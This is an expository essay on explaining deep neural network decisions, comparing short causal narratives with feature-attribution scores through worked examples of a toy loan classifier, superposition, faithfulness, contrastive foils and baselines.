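# Explaining deep network decisions: causal narratives and feature attribution

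## How a deep network reaches a decision, and two ways to account for it

A deep neural network is a program that turns a list of numbers into a decision by passing it through several layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers may stand for the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan form. Instead of a person writing the rules by hand, a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings, of which a large network has billions, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network usually works, but its output doesn't include reasons for the decision. People who must defend a decision, contest it or repair the network want those reasons, and they mostly get them either as a causal narrative, which is a short story about what caused the decision, or as a feature attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each input contributed. Each form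 keeps information that the other leaves out, and either can be convincing but wrong.

### From inputs to a decision

A loan classifier small enough to work through by hand has all the parts needed to show how a deep network reaches a decision. It takes six numbers about an applicant, each on a scale from 0 to 1: debt, income, years in the present job, years at the present address, age of the bank account, and savings. A typical applicant has 0.5 for all six. The applicant in this example has 0.8 for debt and 0.3 for each of the other five.

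Between the inputs and the output lies one layer of two neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The number that comes out is its *activation*. For this applicant the two activations are:

$$A = \max(0,\; 3 \times \text{debt} - 2 \times \text{income} - 1) = 2.4 - 0.6 - 1 = 0.8$$

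$$B = \max(0,\; 0.5 \times (\text{job} + \text{address} + \text{account} + \text{savings})) = 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$$

The output layer then computes one raw score, or *logit*, for each possible decision. Here the logit for refusal is 2A = 1.6 and the logit for approval is 2B = 1.2. To turn logits into probabilities, the network raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This gives about 60% for refusal and 40% for approval, so the network refuses the loan. For a typical applicant, A is 0 and B is 1, so the logits are 0 and 2 and the probability of refusal is 12%.

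Real networks have many more layers and more complex connections, but they have the same basic parts. A language model's final step outputs a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

### Where the concepts are

The two neurons of the loan network have obvious roles because a person picked their weights. A compares debt with income, and B measures how settled the applicant is. When training sets the weights, the neurons may not have such clear roles.

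The tidiest arrangement would be one neuron for each concept. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, a book chapter of 1986, called this a local representation. In a *distributed representation*, by contrast, each concept is a pattern over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Four neurons have room for four concepts under a local code. If each neuron can be on or off, the same four have sixteen possible patterns, and four of those might serve like this:

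| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | on | on | off | off |
| Gorilla | on | off | on | off |
| Car | off | on | off | on |
| Lorry | off | off | on | on |

Besides being economical, a distributed code lets what the network learns about one animal carry over to others that share its neurons. Suppose the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, an example from the same chapter. Training strengthens the connections from the active neurons, 1 and 2, to a "likes onions" output, say by 0.5 each. Chimpanzees now score 1, and gorillas score 0.5 because they share neuron 1, although the network was given no fact about gorillas. Under a local code, this training would have left the gorilla neuron unchanged.

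Cars also score 0.5, through neuron 2, which is absurd. Useful generalisation and harmful interference are the same effect, and further training has to separate them. A weight of −0.5 from neuron 4 brings cars back to zero. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, corrections shift the fact from what all apes share to what is specific to chimpanzees.

This depends on similar things having similar patterns, and in the onion example a person chose the patterns. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) showed that training can find such patterns. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to activate the right answer among 24 people in two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Each person had a separate input neuron, so the input didn't show which people were similar,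 and the network had to represent all 24 with a layer of six neurons. In each of two runs, Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in the other.

One of the six neurons had learned to separate English from Italian people, another coded generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network these categories. None of the six coded a person's sex, probably because the relationship word already determines the sex of the answer. So the pattern for Colin represents properties he shares with other people, and no single neuron contains what the network has learned about him.

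### More features than neurons

Researchers call properties such as "English" or "third generation" *features*, which causes confusion because statisticians also use the word for the entries in the data. An *input feature* is one part of what the network receives, such as a pixel, a word, or the applicant's savings in the loan network. An *internal feature* is a property represented inside the network, such as "debt outweighs income" in the loan network. It is usually represented as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron's activation.

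Specialists have no agreed definition of an internal feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

They mainly studied what happens when a network has more useful features than neurons. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five as directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more internal features than there are neurons, so that the features overlap, is called *superposition*.

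Rarity matters because features that occur together can produce false readings. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activations point in that feature's direction. When five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, one feature at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. A small negative constant removes the 0.31, and the cut-off at zero removes the negative readings. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, their sum points straight at the corner between them, and the network gets its strongest reading for a feature that is absent. If features rarely coincide, this mistake is rare, and the benefit of storing more features outweighs it. The trade-off improves greatly in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially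 with the number of dimensions.

Superposition forces some neurons to respond to several features, as *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) explains. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, and the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives several counterexamples. For instance, two features can lie at right angles to each other but diagonally to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

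In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how polysemantic real networks are. A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years researchers took it as evidence of superposition. Cammarata, who had helped establish that reading, withdrew it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire. The new reading, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also estimated, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. The same summary reports two sceptical responses: Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research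 Center said that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood.

Later measurements support part of the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, and in each case it adds the name "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have a single dominant role, though some are polysemantic. They also found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised prediction error by 2.9%.

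A decision depends on many thousands of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted how many neurons had to stay on for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the count went from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. For someone who has to explain a decision, this number matters more than the dispute over labels, because even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a full list of those that shaped a single token in the largest model would be as long as several novels.

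### A story and a table

Any usable explanation therefore leaves out nearly everything, and the two common forms leave out different things. In a *narrative account*, the explainer describes in connected sentences how a few causes led to the decision. An *attribution account* is a set of numbers, each measuring how much one input or internal feature contributed to the output. These contributions are measured relative to a reference input, called the *baseline*. For the refused loan, the baseline could be the typical applicant.

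Here is a narrative account of the refusal:

> The applicant's debt was high and their income was too low to offset it, which raised the activation of the neuron that compares the two. The score for refusal therefore rose above the score for approval, and the network refused the loan.

For the attribution account, take the refusal logit minus the approval logit. This margin is −2.0 for the typical applicant and +0.4 for the refused one, so there is a difference of 2.4 to share out among the inputs. Several rules exist for doing so (formulas come later). One of them, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change from typical to actual values, gives:

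| Input feature | Contribution to refusal |
|---|---|
| Debt | +1.2 |
| Income | +0.4 |
| Years in present job | +0.2 |
| Years at present address | +0.2 |
| Age of bank account | +0.2 |
| Savings | +0.2 |
| **Total** | **+2.4** |

The story leaves out the four small contributions, as any storyteller would, but together they come to 0.8, twice the final margin. Had those four inputs been typical, the margin would have been −0.4 and the applicant would have had the loan, with the same debt and income. The word "therefore" in the story is misleading because debt and income were not enough to cause the refusal. They raised the refusal score to 1.6, which is still below the typical approval score of 2.0. The four small contributions then lowered the approval score to 1.2. Whether a story that omits such things can still count as true is a separate question.

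The table includes the small contributions but omits the order of events and the mechanism. It lists low income at +0.4 without showing that this value depends on the debt. At a typical level of debt, lowering the income from 0.5 to 0.3 would have left neuron A at zero and changed nothing.

A second network illustrates the loss. It has no inner neurons and computes the margin directly, as 4 × debt − 2 × income − (job + address + account + savings) − 1. It refuses the same applicant by the same margin and yields the same table. But if the applicant pays off a little debt, reducing it to 0.72, the original network approves the loan by 0.08, while the second refuses it by 0.08. An applicant who had only the table could not tell which network was in use, or whether paying off that much would help.

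Scores for internal features recover some of the mechanism. In the original network, neuron A contributes +1.6 and neuron B +0.8, while the second network has no such neurons to score. Scores for two neurons are easy to read, but with 286,000 the explainer again has to choose which ones to include.

### Faithful and plausible

Both accounts of the loan at least describe the network that made the decision, but many explanations don't, and readers have trouble noticing. If the bank had cited missed payments in its letter, most people would have accepted that as a reason to refuse a loan, even though this network receives no information about payments.

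Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. Systems run this risk when they train a separate component to write explanations from human examples, because the training rewards text that resembles what a person would say.

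Numbers can mislead too, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A fictional system highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. So neither usefulness nor human approval is evidence that an explanation is faithful. The worry extends to real systems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that attribution and several other methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

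Faithfulness is much harder to measure than plausibility because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. Researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, since the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and will differ from the model on some inputs. They would rather have researchers measure the degree of faithfulness, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs, and judge whether it is enough for the intended use.

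## When a short causal story can be true of a decision

Every causal story leaves things out, usually without harm. "My bus was cancelled" can be a true account of why someone came late to work, although it omits the traffic, the alarm clock and much else. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) uses this example to show that everyday explanations serve their purpose without going deep. The story of the refused loan was worse because the causes it named were not enough for a refusal.

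Two checks can catch this fault. The first is to reset everything the story omits to its baseline value. If the decision stays the same, the named causes were enough to produce it. The second is to restore those values and reset the named causes instead. If the decision changes, the named causes were needed. The loan story fails the first check and passes the second. A story that passes both can omit a great deal and still be true in the sense most listeners will give it.

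### Why short stories fail

Suppose 303 internal features contribute to a decision. Three of them contribute 1.0 each and the other 300 contribute 0.02 each, so the total is 3 + 6 = 9. A story that names the three largest covers one third of the total. Suppose also that the network outputs "yes" whenever the total is above 5. The three largest features are not enough for a "yes", because they add up to only 3, and they are not needed for one, because the other 300 add up to 6. A story that covered 90% of the total would have to name at least 258 features.

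Real networks may often work like this. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) argue that deep networks can make reliable decisions by modelling a very large number of weak regularities in the training data. Some of these regularities occur only by chance in that data, and nothing in the network distinguishes them from the rest.

The contributions add up in the invented case, but in the loan network the effect of income depends on the debt. A story can easily include one such interaction, as in "the low income mattered because the debt was high." However, 303 features form 45,753 pairs and about 4.6 million triples, any of which might interact. Frosst and Hinton point out that in the middle layers of a deep network, the effect of one neuron depends on all the others in its layer, so its role is hard to describe in isolation. Even with two inputs,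 it isn't obvious how to divide the credit if the output needs both.

Networks can also have more than one way to produce the same answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between positions in the text) was disabled, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might create this redundancy.

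Suppose that layer 10 supplies the fact that determines an answer, and that layer 14 would supply it if layer 10 failed. Layer 10 then produced the answer, but the answer would have been the same without it. People tend to hear "because of layer 10" as meaning both that layer 10 produced the answer and that the answer would have been different without it, so the explainer has to say which is meant. An explainer who measures importance only by removing layers will wrongly conclude that layer 10 did almost nothing.

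The remaining difficulty is explaining what the network has learned as a whole. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but nobody can summarise what its millions of weights encode after training. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a similarly short list for Go, and a student who has learned any small set of rules could still improve a lot by learning more.

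Lillicrap and Kording suspect that recognising objects resembles Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from any general principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network has to store such facts to use them. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions.

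Even if a network has no compact description, a short causal story can be true of a single decision. A telephone directory has no compact description either, but one line of it explains why the operator gave out a particular number. However, "The network refused the loan because the debt was high" sounds like a rule, and listeners will apply it to the next applicant, for whom it may be useless if the network follows no compact rule.

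### A case where three causes are enough

A short causal story can be true of the decision if we change the contributions to 2.9 for each of the three large features and 0.001 for each of the other 300. There are still 303 features, the total is still 9, and the network still outputs "yes" when the total is above 5.

| | Spread out | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest features | 3.0 | 8.7 |
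| Other 300 features | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Share of the total that the story covers | 33% | 97% |
| Answer with only the three | No | Yes |
| Answer without the three | Yes | No |

In the concentrated case, the story passes both checks, though it needs a short clause saying that any two of the three would have been enough. Neither the size of the network nor the number of active features distinguishes the two cases, so an explainer has to measure how the contributions are distributed before deciding whether to tell a story.

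Some real prediction problems seem to depend on only a few factors. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release, and it needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that three rules about age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest just as accurately. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, makes the stronger claim that the output of a risk tool with 137 variables can be predicted from age and previous convictions alone. But the study by Dressel and Farid that Zerilli cites also compared accuracy, and equally accurate models can make different decisions. Two models that are each right about 70% of people can disagree about as many as 60% of them. So the three rules could replace COMPAS, but they can't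 be used to explain why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a high score.

### A tree in place of the network

In a 2018 interview with Wired, Hinton argued that people can't explain their decisions either. He said that people asked for their reasons "make up a story", and that regulators should judge AI systems by how well they perform.

Performance tests on thousands of decisions can show a bank that its network refuses one group more often than another at the same level of risk, which no account of a single refusal would reveal. But the tests are of little help to an applicant who suspects that the bank refused the loan because of an error in the file. Human confabulation is also poor evidence that no short causal story about a network's decision can be true. People invent reasons partly because they can't observe their own neurons, whereas researchers can record every activation in a network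 and repeat the decision with any change they like.

A year before the interview, Frosst and Hinton had tried another way to get decisions that people can follow. They used a network to train a *soft decision tree*, which sorts an input through a series of questions. At each branching point *i*, the tree computes the probability of going right:

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)$$

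Here **x** is the list of pixel values, **w**ᵢ is a learned "filter" with one weight for each pixel, bᵢ is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each endpoint, or leaf, of the tree contains a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. The tree's answer comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach, and the explanation is the list of filters on the path to that leaf, of which there are eight in a tree of depth 8. Averaging over all the leaves makes the tree slightly more accurate, but then the explanation must include all 255 filters.

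The training targets mixed the correct labels with the network's own predictions, a technique called *distillation*. These targets are more informative than labels alone, since they can indicate, for example, that a certain 3 looks a little like an 8. The test accuracies were:

| Task | Neural network | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
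| Capital letters, described by numerical attributes | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| Outcome of a Connect 4 game from the board | Not reported | 78.63% | 80.60% |

On digits, distillation closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network, but the distilled tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On letters, it closed about a sixth of the gap.

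Some of the filters are easy to interpret. One near the bottom of a digit tree separates 3s from 8s using the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. The first filter of the Connect 4 tree separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But a digit image has 784 pixels, so eight filters contain more than 6,000 weights, and a person has to view each filter as a picture and guess what it detects. Lillicrap and Kording cite the tree as a sign that even digit networks are hard to compress into a form people can read. The tree is only weak evidence for this, because a different kind of description might be easier to read.

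A more basic limit is that the tree imitates the network's answers but, as Frosst and Hinton write, "works in a completely different way". The eight filters explain the tree's decision but would be a false account of the network's. Frosst and Hinton therefore proposed letting the tree make the decisions.

### Whether predicting the decision is enough

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends the same kind of replacement, using a readable model from the start. Contrary to the usual objection, Rudin argues, such models are often no less accurate on structured data with meaningful entries, such as age or income. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to errors in the data and false assumptions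 about how the data had arisen. The digit results don't refute Rudin's claim about structured data, since a single pixel means little by itself. For images, Rudin makes only the weaker claim that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

This advice is persuasive for a bank that has six numbers per applicant, but it is less useful for tasks such as translation, which nobody knows how to do with a short list of rules.

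Rudin also argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the network completely would be equivalent to it and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. This argument is strong against the kind of explanation Rudin has in mind, a second model that imitates the network, but weaker against a statement about one decision. "These three features were enough for this answer, and without them it would have been different" can be exactly true without reproducing what the network does with any other input.

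Zerilli, by contrast, defends short explanations even when they don't describe the mechanism. When a town council bans tall buildings, people accept two or three considerations, put in terms of what the council believes and wants, without needing to know what happened in the councillors' brains. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Zerilli proposes to treat a network in the same way, as if it had beliefs and goals, whenever doing so makes its behaviour easier to predict. On this view, a brief explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it lets people predict the system's outputs much better than chance, including for new inputs.

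One of Zerilli's examples is a classifier that labeled an animal a wolf rather than a husky if there was snow in the picture. That explanation is short, predicts what the classifier will do, and gives a person all they need to reject the basis for its decisions.

Rudin and Zerilli disagree most clearly about a hypothetical model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and receives no information about race. Since race correlates with both inputs, an explanation that cites race might predict the model's scores well. Rudin denies that it explains what the model is doing. Zerilli concedes that it would be somewhat misleading but still considers it valuable, because it reflects a real connection between race and the facts the model uses.

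Changing the defendant's race in the records while leaving the criminal history alone doesn't change the score, but changing the history can. The explanation that cites race therefore predicts the score well but is false as a causal story. A regulator may still find it useful for learning which groups the tool burdens, but it will mislead a defendant about which entry to challenge.

Zerilli also admits that the approach struggles when many features contribute about equally, as the 300 small features do. Naming a few of them doesn't support good predictions, and naming them all defeats the purpose of a short explanation. Engineers need deeper explanations to repair malfunctions, and sometimes knowing the system's reason isn't enough to judge it. One system associated asthma with a better chance of recovering from pneumonia. The likely cause was that hospitals treated patients with asthma more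 aggressively, which nobody could have learned from the correlation alone.

### Reasons of different strengths

Hornischer and Leitgeb, in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, keep the vocabulary of reasons but tie it to measured activations. They treat each neuron as a reason for or against various propositions, such as "this image shows a 3". To find its strength, they take a sample of inputs and give each one a weight of *e* raised to the power of the neuron's activation. They then compare the odds of the proposition before and after this weighting:

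$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}$$

Suppose the sample has four images, two of which show a 3, so the odds of a 3 start at 1. A neuron has activation 2 on both 3s and 0 on the other two images. The weighting raises the odds to *e*², and the strength is 1. If the activations were swapped, the strength would be −1, which would count as a reason against a 3.

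For a group of neurons, the method first adds up their activations on each input, so one short statement can cover many weak reasons. If 300 neurons are each 0.02 more active on 3s than on other digits, each has a strength of only 0.01, but the group has a strength of 3. A group of three neurons, each 1.0 more active on 3s, has a strength of 1.5.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested these strengths by changing activations. In LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, they altered the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit. For every digit except 1, the network then always gave a different answer. Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. They also had a small language model classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Changing ten of the 896 numbers in the model's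 last layer reversed 97.9% of its correct "positive" answers, and a similar change reversed 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones.

Only ten numbers had to change, but the changes were extreme, so the result supports short causal stories less than it seems to. The "positive" test replaced each of five numbers with its mean minus five times its current value, so a number at its mean *m* would become −4*m*. The result shows that changing these numbers drastically can change the answer. It doesn't show whether they produced the original answer or were only a few large features among hundreds of small ones. Hornischer and Leitgeb leave to future work whether the many reasons in a network can be condensed into a smaller structure that people can understand.

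### None found, or none there

The loan network allows such a condensation because the four inputs that the original story left out affect the decision only through their sum, in neuron B. An explainer can therefore treat them as one factor, how settled the applicant is, and say, "The debt outweighed the income, and the applicant was less settled than is typical. Neither would have led to a refusal without the other." This story is about as short as the original and omits nothing that affected the decision. It needs only two factors, whereas an explainer who can use only the names of the six inputs has to mention all six.

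The same could happen with the 300 small features. If they all measure one property, such as how formal a letter is, a story with four items covers the whole 9. But the features have to rise and fall together, because otherwise the new label only names a collection of separate features.

A tradition in philosophy and computer science connects this with understanding in general. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, discuss the idea that to understand something is to compress it, which Wilkenfeld introduced into the philosophy of understanding in 2018. In its usual formal version, a model *M* compresses data *D* if

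$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

where *L* is length in bits and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the length of whatever remains to be specified once the model is known. Read as a formula about explanations, *M* is the story and the second term is everything that the story leaves to be listed separately. Naming three features out of 303 keeps the first term small at the price of a large second one. A good new unit can reduce the sum.

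Queloz and Beckmann argue that compression and understanding are closely linked but not identical. Kepler compressed two decades of planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating common words, without learning anything about planets. An explainer who invents labels only to shorten a list likewise learns nothing about what the list describes. They also argue that human knowledge takes a simple form partly because people have to teach it and demonstrate it to each other. A network trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which is accurate but too complex to communicate.

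Sarkar reaches a related conclusion from the size of networks. People can absorb only so much explanation, so as networks grow, a story has to leave out a larger share of the detail. That is true of the total amount of information, but a good summary can still include the causes, as the improved loan story shows.

How far better units will help is an open question. Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, but they doubt the usual analogy with the physics of gases. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique. They also suggest looking for a proof that no meaningful description of a complex trained network is possible.

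Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the optimistic view as a conjecture, whose weaker form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. They offer no argument for it. It would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people can't grasp even with good explanations and tools.

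The claim that no short story exists is therefore incomplete until it specifies the units, the maximum length and the precision required. It also depends on the question, since "why this applicant and not that one?" may have a short answer when "why this decision?" has none. Once these are fixed, it is sometimes possible to prove the claim. For example, in the spread-out case, no list of fewer than 258 features covers 90% of the total. If the units are left open, failing to find a short story proves little, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of arbitrary data.

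The search method also matters. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) studies how to convert networks into ordinary decision trees. Learning such a tree from a network's answers alone is hard. The paper gives an algorithm that also uses the network's internal structure and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. The algorithm relies on the network representing the tree's intermediate steps in a simple form. Where that holds, a researcher who can only query the network may miss a short description that one with access to the activations finds quickly. Researchers who find no short description should report which units and methods they tried.

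## Choosing the question the explanation must answer

A developer looking for a fault and an applicant who wants the money need different answers to the question "Why did the network refuse the loan?" Before running any method, the person explaining the decision has to choose which output to explain, what to compare it with, and which units to use. Attribution software returns equally precise-looking numbers whether or not anyone has thought about these choices.

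### Which output, in which units

In the loan network, "the decision" could mean the refusal logit, the margin between the two logits, or the probability of refusal. Debt and income account for the whole rise in the refusal logit above its typical value, because the other four inputs affect only the approval logit. So the faulty story about high debt and low income fully answers "Why was the refusal logit so high?" but doesn't answer "Why did the network refuse?", because the refusal depended on both logits.

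The margin and the probability always give the same verdict, but they can give different impressions of how much an input mattered. Changing the four smaller inputs from typical values to the applicant's always adds 0.8 to the margin. The same change adds about 11 percentage points to the probability if debt and income are still typical (from 12% to 23%), and about 20 points if they already have the applicant's values (from 40% to 60%). The margin is therefore easier to divide among the inputs, but most readers find probabilities easier to understand. An explainer can divide up the margin and report the probability separately.

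The explainer also has to decide what to score, whether single pixels or whole objects, six entries on a form or two neurons. This depends partly on what the reader can check. An applicant can look up how many years the bank has on file for the present address but can't use the activation of neuron B, though a developer can.

### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, writes the typical question as "Why P rather than Q?" P is the *fact*, and Q is the *foil*, what the person expected instead. For the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the foil could be that she left it closed, that she opened the window, or that Michael opened the door.

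Whether an answer is good can depend on the foil. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. "Because he hates tea" would explain the choice of water over tea.

Since people often leave the foil unsaid, the explainer has to guess it or ask. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), another paper by Miller, says that people ask such questions when an event surprises them, and that they are more likely to ask "Why crow rather than magpie?" than "Why crow rather than emu?"

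A foil can also make a true answer much shorter. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "crow", and 303 features of the photograph add the following amounts to three of its logits:

| Feature | Crow | Magpie | Emu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 small signs of a bird, 0.02 each | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Perching on a branch | 1.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Short neck | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Dark belly | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
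| **Logit** | **9.0** | **6.0** | **2.0** |

"Why crow?" has no short answer here. The crow column is the spread-out case again, in which the three largest features supply only a third of the total. But if the question is "Why crow rather than magpie?", the explainer can subtract one logit from the other:

$$z_{\text{crow}} - z_{\text{magpie}} = (6 - 6) + (1 - 1) + (1 - 1) + (1 - (-2)) = 3$$

Features that support crow and magpie equally cancel out when the two are compared, so the answer "because its belly is dark" is complete even though it omits 302 features. It also explains the relative probabilities. The dark belly gives crow a 3-point lead, which makes crow *e*³, or about 20, times as probable as magpie, regardless of the 8 points that the two birds share. If the question is why crow rather than emu, the dark belly cancels out too, and the answer is the perching and the short neck,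 which contribute 4 and 3 points.

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton gave a general rule for explaining why P rather than Q, which *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes. The explanation must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Lipton also argued that these contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain "why P?" questions. *Explainable AI* (2017) concludes from this that an explainer can give a complete answer without knowing all the causes of the event.

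For a network, this is true only if the omitted features cancel, which has to be checked. If each of the 300 small signs added 0.01 to the magpie logit instead of 0.02, together they would contribute 3.0 to the difference between the logits, as much as the dark belly, and the short answer would cover only half of that difference. In the loan network nothing cancels, since no input affects both logits.

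*Explaining Explanations in AI* also cites a sceptic, Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can deal with contrasts and don't need replacing. The subtraction gives this view some support, because the contrastive answer comes from the same contributions as the plain one, and the foil adds only a reason to leave most of them out.

The choice of foil can leave out causes the developer needs to see. Explaining why a classifier chose its label rather than "magpie" omits everything that led it to label the object a bird. If the photograph actually shows a black umbrella on a branch, the developer needs to see those causes, and the right foil is "umbrella". An explainer who picks the foil can also pick one that hides something embarrassing, so the explanation should state the foil.

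### Compared with whom

A foil is another output for the same input, whereas a baseline is another input. An applicant who asks, "Why did my neighbour get a loan when I didn't?" is using the neighbour's application as the baseline.

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see in a model with no hidden parts. Suppose a lender computes

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt}$$

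and an applicant has an income of 5 and a debt of 2, which gives a score of 4. In a model this simple, the contribution of each input is its weight times its distance from the baseline. Against a baseline with income 4 and debt 3, income contributes 2 × (5 − 4) = +2 and debt contributes −3 × (2 − 3) = +3. Other baselines give other numbers:

| Baseline (income, debt) | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Total difference |
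|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | −1 | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| (7, 1) | 11 | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | +10 | −6 | +4 |

Between the first two rows, both signs flip and the larger contribution moves from debt to income. Both rows are correct. The (4, 3) row explains why this applicant scored higher than someone with a lower income and more debt, and the (7, 1) row explains why the applicant scored lower than someone with a higher income and less debt. The zero baseline is convenient for programmers, but it compares the applicant with a person who has no income and no debts, and few people would ask about that. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, two common attribution methods, also require a choice of baseline, so it needs to be reported with their scores.

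American lenders face this choice when they refuse credit, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, describes two acceptable ways to select those reasons from a scoring system. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants.

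The two methods can give very different reasons for the same decision. Suppose the pass mark is 10, applicants who just pass have an average income of 7 and debt of 1, and all applicants have an average income of 4 and debt of 3. Our applicant scores 4 and fails. Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant lost points on income (−4) and debt (−3). The comparison with all applicants gives no reasons for the refusal, because the applicant is better than average on both factors. A selective lender that uses the second method may therefore be unable to give a refused applicant any reasons in the letter.

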